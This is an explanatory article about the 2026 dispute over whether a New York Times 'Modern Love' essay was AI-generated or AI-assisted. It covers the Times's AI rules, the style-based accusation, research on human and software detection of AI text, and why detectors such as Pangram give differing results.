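# The AI-assisted "Modern Love" essay in The New York Times

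## The column, its contributors and the rules on AI before 2026

"Modern Love" is a weekly column in The New York Times in which people from outside the paper write about their own relationships. In autumn 2025 it ran an essay by the Canadian writer Kate Gilgan. Dupré's *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article*, published by the technology site Futurism, reports that in March 2026 Becky Tuch of the publication Lit Mag News posted a passage from the essay on X and wrote that it read "EXACTLY like AI slop", slang for careless machine-made text. Tuch was judging only by its style. The Atlantic then reported that AI detectors, programs that estimate from wording alone whether a language model produced a text, also suggested the essay was AI-generated. Livingstone's *AI in The New York Times “Modern Love” Column* quotes Gilgan telling the magazine that she had used several chatbots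 for "inspiration and guidance and correction" but had copied and pasted none of their language. Nobody disputes that AI assisted the essay, but it is unknown how many of the published words, if any, AI generated.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted

Much of the argument over the essay depends on two terms that people often use interchangeably, "AI-generated text" and "AI-assisted writing". A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in response to an instruction. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on such models. AI-generated text is text that a language model produced and somebody published with little or no human rewriting. AI-assisted writing is a much broader term that covers any writing for which a person used a language model at some stage, from brainstorming to rephrasing, regardless of who or what composed the final words.

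If a writer asks a chatbot whether a paragraph wanders, is told that it does, and fixes it alone, the essay is AI-assisted but none of the wording is the chatbot's. If another writer asks the chatbot to rephrase the paragraph and keeps the answer, the essay is still AI-assisted, but it now includes an AI-generated paragraph. Both writers could honestly say that they used AI as an editor. It makes little difference whether the second writer pasted in the new paragraph or typed it out by hand, so even a true statement about pasting can't settle whose wording a text contains.

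A guest contributor is a writer, paid or unpaid, who is not on a newspaper's staff. The Times calls a contributor under one of its contracts a "freelancer". Disclosure means telling readers, on or beside the piece, that AI was used and how.

### How "Modern Love" chooses its essays

KQED's *Celebrating 20 Years of ‘Modern Love’* dates the first column to October 31, 2004. Daniel Jones has edited it from the start, according to his publisher's author page, Hachette Book Group's *Daniel Jones*. The column has since led to a podcast, books, live shows and television versions in four countries. Jones said in RNZ's *New York Times 'Modern Love' editor on what he learned* (2024) that most submissions deal with finding love, losing love or trying to keep love alive.

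*Call for Submissions* (Gassman, 2026), a post on a blog for writers, reproduces the column's submission rules. Writers email a finished essay of 1,500 to 1,700 words rather than pitching an idea, so the Times learns of a first-time contributor's essay only after it is written. The essay must be previously unpublished and "entirely true", with no pseudonyms, composite characters or invented scenes. The column takes submissions from September to December and from March to June, tries to answer within three or four months, and pays for the essays it prints.

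Jones put the volume at about 10,000 submissions a year in 2024, and at 200,000 over two decades, which is the same average. At one essay a week, the column publishes 52 a year, or about 0.5 percent of submissions (one in 192). The Write Life's *The Quest for a Modern Love Byline* (2021) reported around 8,000 submissions a year and an estimate from Jones that about 1 percent were accepted. Its author thought the estimate generous, and 1 percent of 8,000 would be 80 essays, more than a weekly column can publish in a year.

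These figures are averages. Jones reads submissions with colleagues, including Miya Lee (Hachette Book Group, *Miya Lee*), and they pick the essays they like. A writer who knows their tastes should do better than one in 192, and the possible benefits make those tastes worth learning. Susan Shapiro, a writing teacher who placed two essays in the column after twelve rejections, told The Write Life that about 50 of her students had published there and that five of those essays had led to books. Another contributor, Melanie Bishop, found the experience more exciting than publishing a novel and went on to teach a class on the "Modern Love" essay for Stanford's continuing studies program. Caren Chesler got no book deal and, as far as she knew, no assignments from her essay, though she felt more confident for a year or so.

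Writers study the column, and by 2021 there was a small trade in helping them do it. Chesler marked which paragraphs in old essays were present action and which were memory, and counted how many of each came before a switch. Bishop advised reading Jones's books and his tips, which somebody had gathered from the column's Facebook page into a shared document. *The Writer* magazine had run an analysis of the column. The Write Life said the essays have "a sort of formula" in which the crux comes in the first line and the narrator ends up changed. Shapiro disagreed, saying that Jones simply has to fall in love with a piece. The habits of the five contributors interviewed show that tailoring an essay to this column and its editor was ordinary practice long before chatbots, but they can't show what separates an accepted essay from a rejected one, because all five had succeeded.

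Gilgan used chatbots for the same research. In a later interview with Dupré, *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*, she described asking them to summarize everything on the internet about getting into the column, instead of reading other people's articles on what Jones looks for.

Accepted essays also change before publication. Kerry Egan submitted about 1,650 words, and Jones cut them to exactly 1,500, tightening a couple of sentences. He asked Chesler to add 250 words. Bishop learned that the column rarely keeps a writer's own title. Other essays needed almost no editing, and Hannah Selinger's took a single specific edit. Any "Modern Love" essay may therefore contain some of its editor's wording, which makes it harder to infer the author's writing habits from the published text.

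According to these writers, Jones checked facts and consent. He telephoned contributors before publication, partly, Chesler thought, to make sure that everyone named had consented, and he told Selinger that she would need permission from the man she had written about. None of the five mentioned being asked how they had written their essays, which date from 2009 to 2019, when there was little reason to ask.

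### Earlier cases in other newsrooms

By the time Gilgan's essay ran, editors had reasons to ask. In 2023 Futurism reported that the technology site CNET had been quietly using AI to publish articles full of errors. Later that year it found that Sports Illustrated had run AI-generated product reviews under the names of writers who did not exist. The reviews came from an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, which had placed similar material with more than two dozen news outlets. Problems followed at the Chicago Sun-Times, Wired and Business Insider in 2025, and at Ars Technica in February 2026. Dupré groups these four cases as a mixture of hidden AI text, seemingly fake writers and fabricated quotes. Ars Technica fired one of its own writers over a quotation that AI had made up, Dupré recalled in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*.

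In most of these cases, the problem could be confirmed by checking whether a product reviewer existed or whether a politician or programmer had said the quoted words. A personal essay offers much less to check. Even if its author is real and every event in it happened, that doesn't establish who wrote the sentences.

### What the Times allowed its staff

The Times wrote its first public AI rules with checkable errors in mind. Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, and Zach Seward, the editorial director for AI initiatives, issued a short set of principles for the newsroom and the Opinion section, which InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles* reprinted. The paper adopted the principles on 14 March 2024, and they were public by 17 May, when Conffab's *Principles for Using Generative A․I․ in The Times’s Newsroom* (2024) linked to them.

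The first of the three principles is that generative AI is a tool in the service of the paper's mission. The second is that its use must start from facts that Times journalists have vetted and end with review by editors, with the work "managed by and accountable to journalists" throughout. The third is that the paper should tell readers how it made its work and, where it makes "substantial use" of generative AI, explain how human oversight reduces risks "such as bias or inaccuracy". Dolnick and Seward did not define "substantial".

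In February 2025 the Times opened AI training to its newsroom, introduced an in-house summarizing tool called Echo and approved a list of outside products, according to internal messages described in Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). The list included Google's NotebookLM and, with the legal department's consent, OpenAI's models through a business account, though not ChatGPT itself. The Times encouraged editorial staff to use such tools for search headlines, summaries, interview questions, research and suggested edits. The training documents included the sample prompt "Can you revise this paragraph to make it tighter?" Staff were not to use AI to draft or significantly revise an article, to get around a paywall, or to process other people's copyrighted material, especially confidential source documents.

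In Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025), Joshua Benton pointed out that the Times was approving products from OpenAI and Microsoft while suing both companies for training models on its articles. He thought the permitted uses were sensible because a journalist can evaluate the output, but that the models were far too prone to making things up to write news copy.

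Staff could therefore use AI for some edits but not for significant revision. A reporter could ask an approved tool to tighten a paragraph, but doing this for every paragraph would at some point significantly revise the article, and the guidance, as Semafor reported it, set no threshold. Part of what Gilgan later described, asking for help to stay on topic within a paragraph or to stick to a theme, looks much like the help staff were allowed to use, though she was not on staff and ChatGPT was not an approved tool.

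As Dupré quoted it in March 2026, the Times's ethics handbook requires human oversight for any use of AI and adds that where "we make substantial use of generative AI", the paper should disclose its process to readers "through clear labeling and explanations". That quotation is later than Gilgan's essay, and the exact wording may be too, but "substantial use" was already the test in the 2024 principles. The word "we" is more awkward, because a newspaper knows what its own desks have done with AI but learns what a guest contributor has done only by asking or being told.

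### What bound freelancers in autumn 2025

It is unclear which AI rule applied to "Modern Love" contributors when the essay ran. The Times had a strict one by the following spring. Its call for "Modern Love" essays, as Gassman copied it in June 2026, barred any material "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools, and any material that a writer had put into one. Nearly the same words appear in a May 2026 memo to all freelancers, which the journalist Pugliese reproduced in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Susan Wessling, the paper's standards editor, called that memo a "periodic reminder" of a "formalized" policy. This implies that the policy was older than the memo, but she gave no starting date, so the policy could date from 2024 or from March 2026.

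Wessling also wrote that freelance contracts require compliance with the Times's policy on ethical journalism, and that the paper expects outside contributors to meet staff standards "as far as possible". If the 2025 contracts had the same clause, the handbook's general AI provisions, in whatever form they then took, also applied to freelancers. In March 2026 the Times dropped a freelance critic who had used AI on a book review published that January. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* quotes a spokesperson who said such conduct was a serious violation "for staff journalists and freelance writers alike". This suggests that the Times believed some standard already bound freelancers at the start of the year. It is weak evidence about AI alone, because the review also contained unattributed material from The Guardian and the spokesperson condemned both the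 AI use and the copying together.

For "Modern Love", the submission page probably matters more than the contract, since contributors write their essays before they deal with the Times. The relevant date is when Gilgan wrote and submitted the essay, which is not public either. Dupré reported in March that the essay was published in November 2025, but in April gave the month as October. If the column kept the same calendar then as it does now, Gilgan could have submitted the essay in the spring window or early in the autumn one.

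The candidate rules lead to different verdicts on the same conduct. Under the 2026 wording, Gilgan broke the rule by running a draft through a chatbot, even if every word in the published essay is her own. Under the February 2025 staff standard, leaving aside which tools she used, the verdict would depend on whether the chatbots drafted or significantly revised the piece, which nobody can determine without her drafts and chat logs. Under the handbook's disclosure line alone, she may have broken no rule, because the duty to label "substantial use" fell on the Times, which could disclose only what it knew.

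## March 2026: an accusation based on style

On Sunday 22 March 2026, Tuch posted on X about "I Was Deemed Unfit to Be a Mother", Gilgan's essay about losing custody of her son, and included a screenshot from it. She wrote that she didn't want to accuse writers falsely, then compared the text to AI slop. She also called "Modern Love" "notoriously competitive, super hard to break into". Part of her complaint was about fairness, since an AI-generated essay would have taken a place that thousands of other writers wanted.

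The Atlantic's report, whose opening appeared on 26 March in RealClearBooks' *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times*, described the column as "months-old". Dupré gave two dates for it, October and November 2025, and November is likelier. Landymore wrote "last November" in *Study*, a follow-up for Futurism in the week of Tuch's post, but may simply have taken the date from Dupré, a colleague. Defector's *Why Would You Ask AI To Tell The Story* is better evidence, because its writer had evidently read the essay and wrote November despite responding to Dupré's April article, which has October. Both dates would be right if the Times put the essay online at the very end of October and printed it a few days later.

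### The excerpt

The passage, as Dupré reproduced it, is 65 words, about 4 percent of a 1,500-word essay. It opens with three sentence fragments about the son's feelings towards his mother. The first two are about what he did not feel ("Not hate. Not anger."), and the third, which begins with "Just", is about what he did feel. This is a negative parallelism, which denies one description and replaces it with another. A shorter one appears a few lines later: "I didn't give up. I shifted."

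The opening fragments also form a group of three, and the last paragraph contains two more. Gilgan lists three things with which she had tried to prove her love (court documents, supervised visits and legal bills), and the paragraph's three sentences begin "I stopped", "I stopped" and "I started". Like the opening, they consist of two rejections and a replacement.

Two of the paragraphs are only five and six words long. Each marks a turn in the story, and setting it on its own line emphasizes it.

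The excerpt also describes few events. It has "the flat finality of a heart" where a reader might expect something the boy said or did, and it never explains what "shifted" means in practice. Livingstone, who writes personal essays and works as an editor, found the same vagueness elsewhere in the piece. Gilgan refers to "a wound" and "heartbreak", and says she began showing up in "quiet, invisible ways", without making clear what these were. Livingstone preferred the passages with specific details, such as the title of a series of children's books, because a language model could not have had access to them.

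That last argument is weaker than it looks. A model can use any detail the writer types in, so a concrete detail can't prove that a person wrote the sentence containing it. Vagueness also has innocent explanations. Livingstone acknowledged that fitting decades into 1,500 words is fairly typical of the column, and a parent writing about her child under her own name has good reasons to leave things out.

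The excerpt lacks some famous signs of AI writing. It has no em dashes and none of the words chatbots notoriously overused, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "testament". The case against these 65 words depends almost entirely on the structure of the sentences and how little happens in them.

### Why editors associate these patterns with chatbots

The best-known list of such patterns is Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, written by volunteer editors in WikiProject AI Cleanup. The group has tracked AI-generated content on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The list includes "not X, but Y" constructions as common patterns in language models' writing, along with the variant "no ..., no ..., just ...", which is nearly the form of Gilgan's opening. It also included the rule of three by August 2025, when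 Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) described it. Readers who saw Tuch's screenshot had therefore had months to learn these patterns. Anyone who wanted to pass off AI text as their own had also had months to learn them, and could easily have removed them.

The Wikipedia editors attribute part of the style to how language models work. A model predicts likely next words based on a vast body of existing text, so it tends towards phrasing that would suit many different subjects. Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make the kinds of answer they prefer more frequent. This pulls the prose further towards what most people find agreeable. Unusual facts, being rare, tend to drop out. In the editors' example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

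This explains abstract nouns better than it explains negative parallelisms. The editors mostly describe the parallelisms, saying that the text sounds as though it is correcting a misunderstanding the reader may not have. In Gilgan's case the correction has a purpose, because a reader could easily assume that a child in this situation is angry with his mother, and the first two fragments rule that out.

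Models learned all of these devices from people. A University of Calgary post (2025) calls the rule of three a staple method in industries such as marketing, and expresses concern about people who don't use AI "but happen to sound like AI". Dupré made the same point about the em dash and quoted a fan fiction writer who had always used it and refused to stop. The Wikipedia editors likewise note that many elements of AI writing also occur in editorials, blogs and fan fiction.

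Wikipedia's editors also built their list for an encyclopedia. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces their caveats from October 2025, about when the essay ran. The editors had drawn the patterns from thousands of cases on Wikipedia and warned that some might not apply elsewhere. The warning matters for a personal essay because sentence fragments and dramatic one-line paragraphs are ordinary in confessional writing, whereas in an encyclopedia article they serve no purpose and call for an explanation.

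According to The Decoder, the editors advise looking for a combination of signs before deciding that a chatbot wrote something. This is sensible, but it helps less with Gilgan's excerpt. Her opening is a negative parallelism, a group of three and a run of very short sentences. A writer who likes that rhythm will produce all three signs with one decision, so counting them as separate clues overstates the evidence.

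### The replies to Tuch

Many people who replied agreed with Tuch, and some posted results from AI detectors. Others told her that the passage read like any "Modern Love" essay. Ann Bauer, a writer whose work the column's editor had edited, said that he had been editing the column for about two decades and "this is what he sounds like". She did not rule out AI, but said she would have recognized the style anyway.

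If Bauer is right, the patterns Tuch noticed may be typical of the column. Daniel Jones may pick essays that have them, and hopeful writers may study the column and imitate it. This is more plausible than Jones adding the patterns by rewriting essays line by line, since most of the edits that contributors have described were light.

Bauer's observation makes the essay's resemblance to AI text much weaker evidence of AI use, because it offers a second explanation for the resemblance. It isn't evidence against AI use, however. Gilgan had asked chatbots how to get into the column, so her essay would probably have sounded like "Modern Love" whether she or a chatbot did the imitating.

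Dennis Hogan, an editor at the magazine Public Books, objected to the accusation, calling it "a pretty bad road to go down" to accuse writers of AI use without evidence. His concern applies even if Tuch was right about Gilgan. If style alone is enough for a public accusation, people who write that way without AI will be accused too, and it is hard to see how they could clear themselves.

Gilgan's later admission that she had used chatbots changed how journalists described the episode. Landymore wrote that Tuch "was onto something", and Dupré that readers had been right to be suspicious. Tuch and these readers were right that AI had played a part, but "AI slop" suggests AI-generated text, and Gilgan admitted only to AI-assisted writing. One correct guess is also weak evidence that the method is reliable. Judging the method would require knowing how often people make the same accusation on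 the same grounds and are wrong, which is hard to establish because wrong accusations rarely end in a confession that settles the matter.

Defector's writer went further, arguing that Gilgan's denial "strains credulity" for anyone who reads the essay, which was "sloplike" enough to attract credible accusations. This argument is close to circular, because the accusations were credible only to the extent that sounding like AI is good evidence of AI authorship, which is the point in dispute. Defector's writer and Livingstone also read the essay knowing that chatbots had been involved. Tuch posted before Gilgan had admitted anything, so her judgment is a better test of what a reader can tell from the text alone.

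### How well people recognize AI text

Hogan treated a judgment of style as no evidence at all. Whether that is fair depends on how often such judgments are correct. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* by showing people 300 nonfiction articles in English, each under 1,000 words. Half were human-written pieces from eight American publications, including The New York Times. For each one, the researchers had a language model write a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers couldn't use the topic as a clue. The readers did not know that the articles came in pairs. They labeled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph.

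Experience using language models for writing made a large difference to accuracy. On the first 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, identified 57 percent of the AI articles but also labeled about 52 percent of the human articles as AI, which is close to what random guessing would produce. Five people who often used language models for writing and editing identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4 percent of the human ones. The first group's average confidence was 4.03 out of 5 and the second's was only slightly higher, at 4.39, so a reader's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

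The five experts then judged the other 240 articles. Some of these came from different models, and the researchers had altered others to evade detection, by paraphrasing them or by instructing the model to avoid the signs the experts had said they looked for. The experts' majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300, an AI article they took for human, so it never labeled a human writer's article as AI.

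The five experts received no training or feedback. The researchers chose the first one after seeing an almost perfect score on the opening batch, which slightly inflates the results for that batch. But they recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds, and the later batches were new to everyone.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations, sentence structure in 36 percent, grammar in 25 percent and originality in 24 percent. Sentence structure includes "not only but also" constructions and lists of exactly three. Tuch's reaction to the excerpt therefore has some support, since people who are demonstrably good at this task do use the patterns she probably noticed. But they relied most on vocabulary, and Gilgan's excerpt has none of the notorious AI words.

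Other clues would have been misleading. One expert cited "short choppy sentences and paragraphs" as evidence that a text was human. Another treated contractions and the words "just" and "actually" as human touches, and Gilgan's excerpt contains both words and two contractions. When the researchers switched to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, which wrote more informally, that second expert caught only 17 percent of its ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones.

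The signs also change as companies release new models, so a reader who learned them from older chatbots may misjudge text from newer ones. In early 2025 Russell and colleagues reported that, according to their experts, AI text tended to avoid dashes, although many readers have since come to see the em dash as a giveaway. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, in its October 2026 version, says that use of "delve" had dropped sharply by 2025 and associates text from mid-2026 onwards with shorter sentences.

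The same page cites two other studies from 2025 with much less encouraging results. In one, people did no better than chance at telling AI text from human text. In the other, which used German theses, they recognized 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones. The Wikipedia editors conclude that people are "notoriously bad" at the task and tell other editors not to rely too much on their own judgment. These results are consistent with those of Russell and colleagues, whose inexperienced readers did just as badly. Only a minority of people, those with a lot of practice, can do the task well.

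### From a good reader to a reliable accusation

It is not known whether Tuch belongs to that minority. Suppose that she does and, for illustration, that one essay in twenty is AI-generated. Out of 1,000 essays, a reader as accurate as the average expert on the first batch would flag 46 of the 50 AI-generated ones and 38 of the 950 human ones. Of the 84 essays flagged, 55 percent would really be AI-generated. That is enough to justify investigating an essay, but not accusing its author in public. For one of the inexperienced readers, the corresponding figure is about 5 percent, roughly the same as the share of AI-generated essays in the whole set.

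A skilled reader with a false positive rate of 4 percent would wrongly suspect about two of the column's 52 essays a year even if AI had touched none. The column has many readers who won't all misjudge the same essays, and only those who suspect an essay have a reason to post, so some accusations against human writers are almost inevitable. The majority vote in the experiment avoided this problem because the five experts independently judged texts that nobody had singled out. The people replying to Tuch had already seen her verdict and a passage she had selected.

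These calculations hold only if the experiment's results apply to Gilgan's essay, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Russell and colleagues used professionally edited journalism and popular science, where a confessional tone is rare, and every AI article in their set was entirely AI-generated. A forced choice between "human" and "AI" has no correct answer for an essay that a person drafted, discussed with several chatbots and revised, if both the person and the chatbots supplied some of the wording.

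### What the column's archive could show

Bauer's explanation could be tested by counting the negative parallelisms, groups of three and one-line paragraphs in "Modern Love" essays published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and seeing how many essays have as many as Gilgan's. At one essay a week, the column had published more than 900 by then, practically all of which must be free of chatbot text. Jones edited the column throughout, so his taste and editing would have shaped both the older essays and Gilgan's. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

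The result would matter because a feature is evidence of AI only if it is more common in AI-generated essays than in human ones of the same kind. Suppose 80 percent of essays a chatbot wrote for the column had patterns as dense as Gilgan's. If 40 percent of the old human essays did too, finding the patterns in a new essay would only double the odds that it was AI-generated, raising a probability of 5 percent to about 10 percent. If only 2 percent of the old essays did, the odds would rise fortyfold, and the probability would go from 5 percent to about 68 percent. Tuch's argument could therefore be strong or very weak, depending on how common the patterns were in the old essays, which neither she nor her critics knew.

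Gilgan's own earlier work would make a closer comparison. She told Dupré that she was first published in 2017, long before she began experimenting with chatbots. Finding the same habits in that older prose would strongly support the view that they are hers.

Not finding them would be harder to interpret. The Wikipedia editors cite research suggesting that people have begun to pick up the habits of language models in their own speech and writing, with effects detectable in podcasts by 2024. Landymore thought something similar was bound to happen to anyone who constantly consulted a chatbot. A writer could absorb the rhythm of a chatbot's feedback, then type every sentence unaided and still produce text that might look much like the chatbot's own.

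## The Atlantic's report and the results of five AI detectors

On 25 March 2026, three days after Tuch's post, The Atlantic published Vauhini Vara's *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times*, an article on undisclosed AI writing in the opinion pages of major newspapers. Vara had learned about the "Modern Love" essay from Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer science professor at Stony Brook University, who had commented on Tuch's post and then run the whole essay through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Vara reports that Pangram estimated more than 60 percent of the essay was AI-generated. She tried four more detectors. Two flagged 30 percent of the essay as likely AI-generated, one found no AI, and one indicated AI but gave no percentage. Gilgan confirmed to The Atlantic that she "did utilize AI as a tool", and Landymore reports that she named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

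A commenter in an online discussion of Vara's article asked how a range from 0 to 60 percent could be useful information. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reprinted a passage of the article in which Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, acknowledged that Pangram sometimes flags human writing as AI-generated and sometimes misses AI text. He also warned that the percentage is hard to estimate with certainty. An article full of typical AI phrasing could be rated fully AI-generated even if a person had written some of it.

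### How Pangram learns to recognize AI text

Early detectors measured a text's perplexity, which is how hard it is for a language model to guess each word. Because models tend towards likely next words, these detectors treated very predictable text as AI-generated. In a July 2026 explanation of its method, Pangram points out that perplexity detectors tend to flag famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, because models process them thousands of times in training and can therefore predict every word. Landymore mentions a viral screenshot in which one detector judged a passage from *Frankenstein* to be "100 percent AI generated". GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, still relies on perplexity and on how much it varies within a text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026.

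Pangram is a neural network that learns from labeled examples and does not use perplexity. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company trained it. They started with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For each document they used, they had a language model write a counterpart. For a review, they asked for another of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length. For an essay, they asked for a suitable title and then an essay with that title. As in Russell and colleagues' experiment, this kept topic and length from being clues to which texts were AI-generated.

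The first round of training used 360,000 texts. Adding more texts at random soon stopped helping, and even with a million the network's accuracy stayed below 98 percent. Emi and Spero think this is because most examples are so easy that the network learns nothing more from them. So they ran the partly trained network on the large pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly labeled as AI. They added those documents and new AI counterparts to the training set, trained the network again, and repeated the process for as long as the results improved.

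The network's false positive rate, the share of human texts it flagged as AI, fell from 2.29 percent to 0.02 percent on documents kept out of its training. The false negative rate is the share of AI texts that a detector fails to flag.

Retraining on mistakes is relevant to Bauer's objection that the excerpt simply sounded like "Modern Love". A program that only counted groups of three would flag every human writer who liked them. Pangram's training corrects for habits that people and chatbots share if the pool contains enough writing by people with those habits. In 2024, reviews and books made up 22 million of the 28 million documents, and 300,000 were creative writing. Emi and Spero list no category for personal essays, so it is hard to know how well the correction works for that kind of writing.

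### What "60 percent" measures

*Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) dates that version to 27 February 2026, so Chakrabarty probably used it. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the previous version, whose network could process up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A "Modern Love" essay was too long for it to score in one pass.

The software cuts a long text into overlapping windows and scores each for AI involvement. Where a score is uncertain or neighboring windows get different labels, it rescores the area with smaller windows to find the boundary. It then converts the window scores into sentence scores and joins neighboring sentences with similar scores into passages. It labels each passage human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. Some detectors, including earlier versions of Pangram, also label a whole document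 "Mixed" when they class some passages as human and others as AI.

The headline percentage is a share of the text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which used Pangram on whole books, spells out one way of calculating it:

AI percentage = 100 × (windows with any label except "human-written") ÷ (all windows)

By this formula, a text with ten windows gets 60 percent whether six of them are lightly AI-assisted or fully AI-generated. Pangram also explains in its guide to scores that 50 percent means half of a document contains "AI-generated or AI-assisted writing". When Pangram (2025) introduced the four labels, it explained that the free version would show lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. The 60 percent score for Gilgan's essay could therefore include passages that the paid version would have labeled as assisted, depending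 on how Chakrabarty ran the test.

Emi and colleagues apply their strongest label, "AI-generated", to text straight from a chatbot and to human text that a chatbot has rewritten so heavily that "AI is the primary author". Light assistance covers corrections to spelling and grammar, updated phrasing and translation. Moderate assistance covers added details, changes of tone and restructuring.

In a technical post about version 3.0, Pangram shows how much its labels depend on what the writer asks the AI to do. The company had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways. Pangram labeled the result "lightly edited" when the instruction was to clean up the text for submission to a literary journal, "moderately edited" when it was to make the language more vibrant, and "fully AI" when it was to rewrite the paragraph in Ishiguro's style.

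People also misread the percentage as a probability. A result of 60 percent doesn't mean there is a 60 percent chance that a chatbot wrote the essay. People misread the scores for individual passages in a similar way. eesel AI's *Pangram 4* quotes the documentation for the latest version, which describes the score as a measure of AI involvement and "not the probability of the displayed discrete label".

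The percentage can also differ from the chatbot's share of the words, because Pangram can't separate human from AI wording within a stretch shorter than about 75 words, according to Emi and colleagues. If a writer kept one sentence from a chatbot in every paragraph, Pangram might label all of those paragraphs as AI-assisted, and the percentage would far exceed the chatbot's share, or it might label none of them. Tuch's 65-word excerpt was below the 75-word minimum for a test of its own.

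The amount of surrounding text can reverse a detector's result. In July 2026 a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in an old post, because Pangram had labeled a section of about 300 words as 100 percent AI, with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that he got the same result for the section, but that Pangram labeled the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as 100 percent human, also with high confidence. Splitting the flagged section into smaller pieces also produced human labels. deBoer says that no language model wrote or edited the post. Outsiders can't check this, but the two results contradict each other whoever wrote it. A likely reason is that Pangram classifies each segment in the context of the whole document and discards outliers. Chakrabarty tested Gilgan's whole essay, which is better than testing a suspicious paragraph alone,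 but an essay of 1,500 words gives the software less context than one of 5,000.

### Why detectors disagree about edited text

When a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, every word has a single author, and a detector can look for the boundary. There is no boundary when a chatbot paraphrases a person's paragraph, because it may have replaced every word while keeping the person's ideas and their order. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) argues that labeling each word or sentence of such a text as human or AI makes no sense, because both parties contributed to all of it. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, but the paper openly reports how badly the company's detector handled edited text at the time.

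They ran it on texts that language models had polished, with changes ranging from very minor to major. The scores should have risen gradually with the amount of polishing, but nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1. A detector built to sort texts into "human" and "AI" has to label an edited text as one or the other, and the label depends on its training examples and the threshold its makers set. Two detectors that label every purely human or purely AI-generated text the same way can still label an edited one differently.

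Thai and colleagues also had several detectors sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. They gave each detector an F1 score from 0 to 100 for each category. For AI-edited text, for example, the score combines the share of edited texts a detector found with how often it was right when it called a text edited. Pangram scored 89.0 on fully AI-generated text but only 43.2 on AI-edited text, and GPTZero scored 89.8 and 50.9.

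Detectors disagree even about texts that one of them labels as clearly AI or clearly human. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 it had labeled as human, leaving out those it had labeled as mixed. The two tools agreed on 88.2 percent. GPTZero labeled 108 of Pangram's 500 AI articles as human, but only 10 of its 500 human articles as AI or mixed. It isn't possible to tell which tool was right without knowing who wrote the articles. But it is fairly common for another detector to find no AI where Pangram finds a lot, and this happened once in Vara's results.

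Another reason for disagreement is that AI editing leaves less consistent traces than AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human texts with AI-edited versions on 14 measures of style. Some linking words were far more frequent after editing, with "notably" appearing 27 times as often as in human writing and "consequently" about 21 times as often. None of the 14 measures captured this, but a detector that analyzes the raw text can. Two detectors that rely on different features may therefore both work well on AI-generated text but disagree on AI-edited text.

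EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, estimates how much AI has changed a text. They took human texts from before the release of modern chatbots and had language models edit them, using a set of 303 instructions. They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One measure converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between them. Another counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close equivalent in the original. To check these measures, they asked three people with long exposure to AI text to pick the more heavily edited text from each pair. They found moderate agreement between the people and the measures.

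Finally, they trained a network to predict the distance from the edited version alone, since in practice only the writer has the original. On the same three-way test, EditLens scored 86.8 for AI-edited text, against Pangram's 43.2. When the researchers edited a text five times in a row, the average score rose with each edit. Pangram has used this method since version 3.0, so the version available in March 2026 should have handled edited text much better than the one in these comparisons. The four detectors that Vara tried may or may not have had anything similar.

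EditLens estimates how much AI influenced a text, but not how the text was written. On a scale from 0 to 1, one round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average. When human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell by 0.33 on average, with wide variation. A human draft that a chatbot has edited several times can therefore get a similar score to a chatbot's draft that a person has revised, although these are opposite cases in the dispute over Gilgan's essay. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues try to separate the two by sorting texts into four classes according to who created and who edited them. They point out that a rule might well treat AI-polished human writing differently from AI writing that someone has disguised.

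Very different kinds of editing can also produce the same total. *MixDetect* (2026) scores AI editing word by word and separates its scope (how much of the text it affects) from its intensity (how much it changes the affected parts). The overall magnitude is the product of the two. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that lightly edits 60 percent of an essay, at an intensity of 0.5, produces a magnitude of 0.3, and so does one that completely rewrites 30 percent and leaves the rest alone. In the first case, one detector could report the scope, 60 percent, and another something closer to the magnitude, about 30 percent, without either being badly wrong.

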